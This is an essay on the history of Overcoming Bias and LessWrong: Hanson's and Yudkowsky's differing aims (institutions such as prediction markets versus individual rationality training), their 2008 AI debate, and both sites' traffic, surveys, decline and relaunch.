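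Hanson's posts on status were related to the blog's original subject. On 2 March 2009 he listed cases in which people reject arrangements that should benefit them. Investors, for example, prefer actively managed funds that lose money on average, and companies prefer a heroic manager to a "decision market", in which bets show which choice is likely to work best. He suspected they did this because they wanted to associate with someone of high status. He wrote that most of his own designs for institutions had run into this problem, so understanding it was a top priority for him. While Hanson wanted to improve institutions, Yudkowsky was about to start a series on how to train people to reason well.

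### Individuals or institutions

Hanson's interest in groups long predated the blog. In *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off* (2001), he asked why anyone should be rational. The usual answer is that outsiders can exploit people who are not. Suppose you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and you own B. An outsider can trade you A for B and a dollar, then C for A and a dollar, and finally B for C and a dollar. You end up with the same B and three dollars less.

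Hanson pointed out that the argument also applies to groups. When a group's members value things differently, a middleman can make money by trading between them. But towns try hard to attract such businesses, because they usually leave everyone better off. Fear of exploitation therefore cannot explain why people mind inconsistency so much more in one person than in a group. He suggested that people use consistency to show off the quality of their minds, perhaps to potential mates. If so, they probably care too much about individual rationality and too little about the group's.

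#### The argument about rationalist clubs

In early November 2008, about ten days before Yudkowsky proposed an online community, Hanson published *The Evil Pleasure* on Overcoming Bias. He quoted the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who wrote that believers prove their loyalty to a group by accepting claims that other groups would find ridiculous. Hanson thought people in general take deep pleasure in sharing with their friends a belief that most others reject, and he called this feeling "EVIL" because, he said, it poisons the mind. He later added that what mattered was agreeing with an in-group against an out-group, whatever the size of either.

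Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, answered on Econlib (2008). He wrote that if Hanson was right, Hanson should stop holding Overcoming Bias meetups, since the people who came surely enjoyed their shared quest and looked down on those who embraced bias. Caplan thought that social pressure could fight bias as easily as encourage it. The economists who ate lunch together at George Mason expected one another to bet on an opinion or change it, and thought less of anyone who did neither. He accepted that such clubs could go wrong. In 1989 he had watched the last stages of the Ayn Rand Institute's purge of the philosopher David Kelley.

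Some of Caplan's readers thought he had misunderstood Hanson. They believed Hanson had warned people not to enjoy being right when others were wrong, and didn't object to like-minded friends meeting. They were probably right, since Hanson invited readers to a meetup at his own home the following March. Still, Caplan had made the case for the kind of group Yudkowsky wanted, whose members would expect good reasoning from each other.

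Patri Friedman, who worked on designs for new societies, objected to Hanson's post for a different reason. He argued that people who enjoy believing a secret truth keep unpopular hypotheses alive long enough to collect evidence for them. Hanson replied in another Overcoming Bias post, *What Belief Conformity?*, that people can explore different hypotheses without holding different beliefs. He had reviewed 16 papers on herding experiments, in which people choose in turn, each seeing a private clue and the earlier choices. The subjects showed no general urge to conform unless the experimenters paid them to. If anything, they trusted their own clues too much, and they leaned towards options that fewer others had picked.

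Hanson saw conformity in religion and politics, where a group's identity depends on a belief that is hard to check. He did not mention rationalist communities in that context, but a group that defines itself by its superior reasoning runs some of the same risk. In his autobiography he describes himself as "not a joiner" who rebels against groups with "our beliefs", especially if members have to keep their criticisms private.

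#### "Rational Me or We?"

Hanson brought the argument to LessWrong on 17 March 2009, five days after Yudkowsky began his series on the craft of rationality and its community. In "Rational Me or We?" he objected to a metaphor that was popular on the site and that Yudkowsky had used in the title of his first post for Overcoming Bias, "The Martial Art of Rationality". The argument has five steps:

1. Martial arts make sense if you assume the worst, for instance that you will be alone and unarmed in a dark alley. Most people keep themselves safer by living in peaceful places and paying others to learn to fight.
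2. Most discussions on LessWrong of how to find the truth assume a similar worst case. Each person has to work everything out from fixed information and cannot trust anybody else.
3. On that assumption, a good test of rationality is a public test of one person's beliefs, formed without help. But it seems easier to design institutions through which people find the truth together than to design such tests.
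4. Subsidised prediction markets are an example. People can bet on the topics they know best and rely on the market for the rest. Specialists can look for one kind of bias wherever it appears, so nobody has to train against all of them.
5. People who respect others enough to work with them should therefore concentrate on institutions that reward each person for improving a common consensus.

To see how the fourth step could work, suppose traders are too optimistic about a drug trial and put its chance of success at 70 per cent. A specialist in this kind of optimism thinks the real chance is 50 per cent. A contract that pays a dollar if the trial fails costs 30 cents, and she values it at 50, so she buys. Her purchases push down the market's estimate of success, and everyone who relies on it gets a better forecast without learning about optimism. The subsidy matters because well-informed traders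 need somebody to win money from, and few people knowingly bet against an expert.

Hanson conceded that individual training might suit "isolated survivalist Einsteins" who had to stop "the coming robot rampage" single-handedly. Regular readers knew that Yudkowsky was the founder who worried about dangerous machines. One reader agreed with Hanson but could not easily explain why without breaking the temporary ban on mentioning AI.

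#### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he was also greatly interested in group mechanisms, but suspected that people could build more interesting systems out of "smarter bricks". He thought Hanson was describing a civilisation that did not exist yet. Prediction markets were still rare and isolated, he said, and outraged opponents had shut down the Policy Analysis Market. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky did seem to see himself as an isolated survivalist in a world of aliens with whom he could not profitably cooperate.

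Yudkowsky explained his doubt with the example of an ideal institution that needs a million supporters, or about one in six thousand of the world's roughly six billion people at the time. Even if the institution attracted exactly the most rational people alive, it would have to reach down to the 99.98th percentile, and he did not think people at that level were rational enough to support it. He preferred institutions that could start with a small group and grow in unfriendly surroundings. He also hoped to train people from the 98th percentile to a much higher level.

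Hanson would hardly have accepted the premise. A market is attractive because it can reward accuracy among people who are not especially rational. But Yudkowsky had a point that somebody has to adopt the market first. Another member imagined that doctors shown an institution that confirmed Hanson's criticisms of medicine would dismiss it as biased or silly, while sincerely believing they were looking for the truth. Hanson himself described much the same difficulty in his post of 2 March. Training would not necessarily remove it, since a manager who takes a course in rationality may still want to make the decisions.

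Another objection was that markets can be used to judge ideas, but somebody has to think of the ideas first. One reader thought that a market full of experts on evolution, mathematics, ethics and AI would never have come up with friendly AI as something to bet on. This counts against relying on markets alone. Other arrangements can produce ideas. One member gave the example of Polymath, a project in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers had invited anyone to help solve an open problem online. Several of its breakthroughs came from people who were not famous, although Gowers and Terence Tao, another leading mathematician, dominated the discussion.

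#### Friedman's reply

Friedman answered Hanson in a post. He had twice nearly died in a car because he was not thinking clearly, and he did not see how a market could have helped. In poker, he wrote, the famous skill of reading an opponent matters only in an occasional hand, but a player's own irrational habits affect every decision. He thought life was similar. A market needs enough public interest to repay the cost of running it, so markets would never cover most of a person's daily decisions. People could also start practising thinking clearly now, whereas better institutions were distant and uncertain.

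Hanson answered that two bad decisions about cars were too little evidence, and that poker was designed to be a contest of individual rationality. He accepted that even real martial arts are useful to everyone to some degree, but said the issue was how large the benefit was.

Other readers thought cars were an awkward example for Friedman to use. Road safety depends heavily on speed limits, insurance, buses and the billions that manufacturers spend on safer vehicles. One reader pointed out that even perfect drivers would not be safe if they could not agree on which side of the road to use. Friedman admitted that the few decisions a person could hand over to an institution, such as those about medical treatment and investment, were among the most important. This weakens his argument from frequency, because a thousand small choices may matter less than one about surgery. Nobody in either discussion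 had data to compare the two kinds of benefit.

#### A craft and a community

Yudkowsky's case for a craft rested partly on the idea that people can pass on skills they cannot put into words. In one of his first LessWrong posts, he noted that many Nobel laureates had studied under other laureates. If they picked up something that no textbook contains, people who practised reasoning together might learn more than people who only read about it. But laureates can also choose the most promising students, so the pattern is weak evidence that they taught those students anything special.

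He also wanted his readers to be able to act together. *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* discussed writers who expected the heirs of the Enlightenment to lose to more united opponents and seemed resigned to it. Yudkowsky did not accept this, because he thought a true rationalist "ought to be effective in the real world". He cared about groups as much as Hanson did, but he wanted people who shared a skill and would support each other's projects, while Hanson wanted mechanisms that would work among strangers who shared only an incentive to be accurate.

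Hanson and Yudkowsky could have written essays in pursuit of these aims on one site, and Hanson did argue for institutions on LessWrong. The joint plan was harder to reconcile with their aims, because it would have made Overcoming Bias the front page of Yudkowsky's community. Less than three months after warning about in-groups, Hanson would have been lending his blog to a group whose members called themselves rationalists. He still disliked the label when Slate Star Codex (2014) quoted his post "Don't Be 'Rationalist'". In that post, he argued that people have a very limited budget of rationality and should not present themselves as rationalists in general, since almost nobody can be honest and unbiased on every topic.

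Hanson did not give this as his reason for ending the joint plan, so it remains an inference. Yudkowsky's reason is better supported. He said in November 2008 that he wanted to start a community, and Hanson later told Masse that this was why Yudkowsky had moved.

Hanson had held his view since at least 2001 and Yudkowsky had used his metaphor since 2006, yet they shared a blog for more than two years, so their different aims alone cannot explain when they split. The difference mattered little while they only published essays side by side, but it began to matter in practice when they needed a new format and one of them wanted to build an organisation of readers.

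### The debate about AI

The two men's longest public disagreement was their debate in late 2008 about self-improving AI. Yudkowsky thought each improvement could make the next one easier, so a single project might overtake the rest of the world very quickly. Hanson expected progress to come from many innovations in many places, which groups would trade and copy, so no one project would get so far ahead.

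The dates make it very unlikely that this debate caused the split. *Whither OB* appeared on 17 November and described the debate as still to come. GreaterWrong dates "The Weak Inside View", one of Yudkowsky's early contributions, to the following day. LessWrong's post list dates "Recursive Self-Improvement" to 1 December and "Hard Takeoff" to 2 December. So before most of the debate took place, Yudkowsky had already proposed a community site and both men had decided to post less. In January, after the debate, Yudkowsky announced the joint plan, which involved closer ties than he had proposed in November. If the debate had soured the collaboration, the plans would probably have moved toward looser ties.

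Yudkowsky had called the debate "long-awaited", so the disagreement was older than the debate, and it may have affected the two men less directly. Someone who thinks one AI project could decide the future has good reason to find and train a few exceptional people, and Yudkowsky had said in early 2008 that he hoped his writing would eventually bring him researchers for such work. Someone who expects change to come from all over the economy has more reason to improve the institutions that everybody uses. Hanson's remark about the robot rampage shows that he saw the connection. The disagreement about AI may thus help explain the two men's different aims, though Hanson was already arguing for group rationality in 2001, years before the debate.

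### Was there a quarrel?

The member who started the June thread suspected a social split, and some people did move. David Balan, one of Overcoming Bias's most frequent authors in its first year, published two posts on LessWrong in July 2009. He could have moved simply because the old blog had become Hanson's, so his move does not show that people had taken sides.

Hanson's behaviour is hard to reconcile with a falling-out. He was an administrator of LessWrong, wrote two of its first posts, and continued to contribute after the joint plan had ended. Friedman found Hanson's "Rational Me or We?" among the site's top-ranked posts, even though it criticised one of the members' favourite metaphors. His status as a founder of the old blog may have helped, but a group that had broken away from him would have been unlikely to vote for his post.

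On 11 July, about a month after the blog became personal, Yudkowsky announced a Bay Area meetup for the next day with Hanson and Michael Vassar, the new president of the Singularity Institute. The announcement shows that Yudkowsky and Hanson were willing to appear together. The collection of their AI debate includes "We Agree: Get Froze", a post written during the argument about preserving people at low temperature after death in the hope of reviving them. It also includes a later debate they held in person in 2011.

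Their later recollections are friendly, or at least matter-of-fact. On his website, Yudkowsky describes Overcoming Bias as an "econblog" by Robin Hanson, which gives Hanson more ownership of it than Yudkowsky's "we" did in November 2008. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson recalled entering the discussion of AI with Yudkowsky, his "co-blogger". He still thought it was the wrong time to put much effort into the risks of AI.

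## How the two sites turned out

LessWrong took about two months to reach the quarter-million pageviews a month that Overcoming Bias had drawn in 2008. Rice, in *LessWrong analytics post*, published the new site's daily counts from Google Analytics, a service that records visits to websites. By month, they add up as follows:

| Month | Pageviews | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | 211,000 | 6,800 |
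| April 2009 | 264,000 | 8,800 |
| May 2009 | 173,000 | 5,600 |
| June 2009 | 179,000 | 6,000 |
| April 2010 | 350,000 | 11,700 |
| April 2011 | 744,000 | 24,800 |

LessWrong's pageviews fell by about a third in May 2009, soon after Yudkowsky finished his series on the craft of rationality. Members were free to write about AI once the request not to discuss it ran out at the end of April, but this did not make up for the loss. The site then recovered without a daily post from him. In April 2010 it had a third more pageviews than a year earlier, and in April 2011 it had nearly three times as many as in April 2009.

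Traffic jumped on a few days, probably because a large site had linked to a post. On 29 September 2010 LessWrong had 40,229 visits, against 5,917 the day before, but those visitors averaged only 1.3 pages each. In April 2011 the average was about four, so by then many people stayed to read. According to LessWrong's page on its own history, the site had over 15,000 pageviews a day at its peak. That figure is much too low, since the daily average in April 2011 was almost 25,000.

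### Who came and who wrote

At first, LessWrong's members were mostly readers of the old blog. In May 2009, Scott Alexander published *Survey Results*, based on answers from 166 people. The average respondent had been reading one or both sites for nearly 14 months, although LessWrong was less than three months old. He estimated that they had read about half of Overcoming Bias, and slightly more of Yudkowsky's posts than of Hanson's. The estimate was rough because he had to convert answers like "most of it" into percentages. Their opinions leaned further towards Yudkowsky, with 85 of the 114 people who had a view on the singularity preferring his version to Hanson's.

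Later surveys asked people how they had found the site. The answers in *2011 Survey Results* and *2012 Survey Results* show how quickly the old readers became a minority:

| | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 1,090 | 1,195 |
| There since Overcoming Bias | 27.7% | 22.4% |
| Came through another blog | 23.8% | 23.5% |
| Came through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story | 18.0% | 22.1% |
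| Came through a friend | 11.1% | 12.4% |

The story was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction about rational thinking that Yudkowsky published online in instalments. Together, the story and the old blog had brought in about 45 per cent of respondents in both years, so LessWrong depended heavily on Yudkowsky to attract readers even after he stopped posting every day. People who answer a survey are usually more attached to a site than other readers, so Overcoming Bias veterans probably made up a smaller share of all readers than of respondents.

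LessWrong depended on him much less for posts. In the 2012 survey, 102 people said they had published in Main, the section for more finished posts, and another 164 had posted only in Discussion, the less formal section. LessWrong therefore had at least 266 authors, compared with a few dozen for Overcoming Bias in its years as a group blog. Many other people did write, though some readers had doubted in 2008 that they would.

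Whether the other authors wrote as well is a matter of taste. In 2012, one survey respondent described the site as containing "the great Sequences, some of Luke's posts, and very little else". In 2010, another member said that comments were getting worse, partly because Yudkowsky was posting less and few other prominent authors wrote about the most interesting subjects. Almost half of the people in the 2012 survey had never posted or commented.

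### Votes and conformity

The surveys give some indirect evidence on whether voting made members think alike. A commenter on the 2011 results combined karma, time in the community and how much of the Sequences people had read into one measure of attachment to the site. Members who scored higher on it were more likely to be atheists and gave a higher probability to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended at length.

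Conformity would produce this pattern, but so would good arguments or the departure of people who disagreed. Members' views on cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, fit conformity less well. The more attached members were more likely to have signed up for it, but they gave it a lower chance of working. Members also disagreed widely about politics. In 2012, 36 per cent called themselves liberals, 30 per cent libertarians and 28 per cent socialists.

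None of this shows how people voted on well-argued dissent, which the surveys did not measure.

Respondents to the 2012 survey guessed the year Thomas Bayes was born and stated how confident they were of being within 20 years. Of those who were about 50 per cent sure, only 17 per cent were right. The roughly 210 respondents who had been around for at least two years and had at least 100 karma did just as badly, so newcomers alone did not explain the result.

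On this question, therefore, members with more karma were not better at judging how much they knew, but one question is weak evidence. A year earlier, members had guessed when Newton's *Principia* was published and judged their own accuracy better than the general public had in a separate experiment, although the least confident did poorly.

### The decline

By late 2012 growth had almost stopped. The number of survey respondents rose more than sixfold between 2009 and 2011, but by an estimated 15 per cent at most over the following year. Turnover was high, and an estimated 300 of the 1,200 respondents were new that year. *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017* (2017) reports 52.2 million pageviews over those eight years, with a general decline from early 2012.

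Around 2013 many of the main writers stopped posting. LessWrong's history page gives several reasons, some of which were signs of success. A local community had grown up in the San Francisco Bay Area, members were busy with new projects, and Yudkowsky's institute had enough supporters for him to concentrate on AI research again. In the EA Forum's slightly different account, Yudkowsky switched mainly to fan fiction and Alexander put most of his work on his new blog, Slate Star Codex.

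By 2015 activity was a fraction of what it had been, and *A Brief History of LessWrong* reports that some people declared the site dead. Readers left more slowly than writers, perhaps because a large archive can keep attracting visitors after its authors have gone. One commenter on the traffic figures observed that pageviews had apparently not yet dropped below their 2010 level, although commenting had.

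Survey turnout is a misleading measure of the site's activity in this period. *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey* lists 1,503 responses in January 2015 and 3,083 in May 2016, when the site was near its lowest point. People who had moved to other blogs probably answered too. The next survey drew only about 300 responses.

The reader who compared community sites to Digg in 2008 had expected growth to ruin the discussion. LessWrong did decline after growing, but his explanation does not fit very well, because growth had slowed before most of the main writers left, and several of them left for something they preferred. The history page does include one reason closer to the fears about conformity, which is that writers could develop a voice on their own blogs without asking whether a subject was within LessWrong's bounds. But that page is the community's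 account of itself, and people who left because they disliked the site may not have written any of it.

### The relaunch and the site today

The people responsible for LessWrong nearly turned it into a read-only archive, as Bostrom had suggested for Overcoming Bias in 2008. Instead, Habryka's team relaunched it on new software in late 2017. At the team's request, Yudkowsky let them publish his book *Inadequate Equilibria* there in chapters to attract readers, so the site opened with his writing, as it had the first time.

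In *Data Analysis of LW*, a member of the team later examined how well this had worked. The number of people publishing posts each month was about three-quarters of what it had been in earlier years. More new users voted and read while logged in than at any time before, though some of them were old members with new accounts. The median post had grown from about 500 words to 1,000.

Comments did not recover. The analyst suspected that people had used the old site partly for things they now did on Facebook and other social media. New users also seemed to leave sooner. By a rough count that the analyst did not fully trust, about 5 per cent were still returning after three months, down from 20 per cent in the past.

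The team kept each post's view count private. Habryka explained that the most viewed posts were often those closest to clickbait or community drama, and that in some areas the more popular posts tended to be worse in his view. He worried that writers would chase views if they could see them.

In 2021 the team became Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that also runs Lighthaven, a conference centre in Berkeley. In its fundraising appeal for 2026, available on GreaterWrong, Lightcone describes 2025 as LessWrong's biggest year so far, with almost twice as many users as in previous years and about 65 per cent more visits. The site had roughly 4.2 million users and 22 million pageviews in 2025. That is nearly two million pageviews a month, more than twice the figure for April 2011.

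AI is now LessWrong's main subject, although Yudkowsky kept it off the site for the first two months. Lightcone describes much of its work in 2025 as an effort to help people understand what powerful AI will mean. It says ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Lightcone was asking for donations, so it had reason to emphasise the site's influence, but it also admitted it was hard to tell whether LessWrong made its readers think better.

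Lightcone estimates that language models send the site hundreds or thousands of visitors a day. People also use the models to write posts. The amount of new material has more than tripled, and much of it breaks the site's rules on AI-generated text. Moderators have to sift through it, and the team rebuilt its moderation tools in 2025 to cope. This supports the view of the reader who admired Hacker News in 2008 and thought that votes could not replace moderators. It counts against the simpler forecast that a large community site must decay, although LessWrong now needs paid staff to prevent that decay.

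LessWrong is expensive to run. The relaunch began with $90,000 in 2017. In 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure spent about $1.7 million on LessWrong and its other projects outside Lighthaven, and it expected to shut down if it could not raise at least $1.4 million for 2026. Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) shows $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million.

### Overcoming Bias without Yudkowsky

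Hanson's blog kept its audience after Yudkowsky left. In a 2010 discussion on LessWrong, one member was surprised that Overcoming Bias was still ahead of LessWrong in usage statistics. The discussion had begun with a complaint about the comments on Overcoming Bias. Another member wrote that the comments had got worse almost as soon as LessWrong opened, and that most commenters now tried to shame Hanson instead of engaging with his arguments.

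The member first thought of karma as an explanation, but Overcoming Bias hadn't had karma in Yudkowsky's time either, and its comments had been pretty good. The member's best guess was that the good commenters had mostly been Yudkowsky's fans and had followed him. The comparison looks like this:

| Site | Votes on comments | Main audience | Comments, in the member's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcoming Bias before the split | No | Both authors' readers | Pretty good |
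| Overcoming Bias in 2010 | No | Hanson's readers | Very bad |
| LessWrong in 2010 | Yes | Largely Yudkowsky's readers | Much better |

Overcoming Bias had no votes before or after the split, so the lack of them cannot by itself explain why its comments got worse, though a change of readers can. Votes may still have helped LessWrong, which had both votes and many of the old commenters. Isolating the effect of votes would require a similar site that had them but had not inherited Yudkowsky's readers.

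The evidence is also only one person's impression. Another member remembered many bad comments on the old blog and thought that karma and compulsory registration had helped LessWrong a great deal. Others pointed out that the subjects had changed. Hanson's front page at the time included posts on romantic relationships, false claims of virginity and free parking, which might attract more casual readers than LessWrong's long posts on reasoning. One member suspected that feminists had come from elsewhere to object to particular posts, but the person who had complained replied that the problem went back a year. Somebody else blamed the way Hanson answered his critics. All of these people were writing on LessWrong, so they had already shown a preference for it.

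Hanson relied on rules instead of votes. According to the later About page of Overcoming Bias, comments should be polite and under 500 words, and a reader's name should normally appear no more than twice among the ten most recent comments, rarely three times, and never four. These limits stop a few people from taking over a discussion, but unlike votes, they do not help readers find the best comments.

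The blog had several authors again only from 2012 to 2013, but Hanson did not say the arrangement had failed. It dealt with a shortage of time much like the one in 2008 and needed no new site or software.

Overcoming Bias later moved to the newsletter service Substack. A copy of its front page saved in May, apparently of 2023, lists eight posts by Hanson from the previous four weeks and none by anyone else. Each post has two numbers beside it, apparently likes and comments. If so, the posts averaged about 33 comments, nearly twice the average in the blog's first year. Readers could also sort posts by "New" or "Top", so the blog now had a simple form of voting. In one of the eight posts, meant for people who paid extra, Hanson invited them to talk with him.

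### What the split changed

LessWrong had 350,000 pageviews in April 2010, and if Overcoming Bias really was still ahead, the two sites together had more than twice the traffic of the old joint blog. These figures do not support a LessWrong member's June 2009 argument that two sites would each have a smaller audience. Some of the growth would have happened without the split. Yudkowsky could have written his Harry Potter story without starting LessWrong, and its readers might have gone to Overcoming Bias instead.

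Even without the split, Overcoming Bias would have had many fewer posts, because Yudkowsky was already planning to stop writing daily before he proposed a new site. The split probably did more harm to its comments. If he had posted there once a week, some of his readers would have stayed to argue with Hanson, but LessWrong gave them another place to talk.

The increase in authors is the change most plausibly due to the new site. Alexander was talented and prolific enough that he might have started his own blog anyway, as he did a few years later. Being able to post where people were already reading probably mattered more to less confident writers.

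It is harder to judge whether Hanson and Yudkowsky were better together, because traffic doesn't measure how much each improved the other's work. Readers in 2009 and 2010 disagreed about how much Hanson had contributed to the old blog, and one recalled his posts as an intermission between Yudkowsky's. Hanson remained interested in the subjects they had shared after the split. Two of the eight posts on his saved front page are about AI, and the blogs he recommends there include Alexander's.
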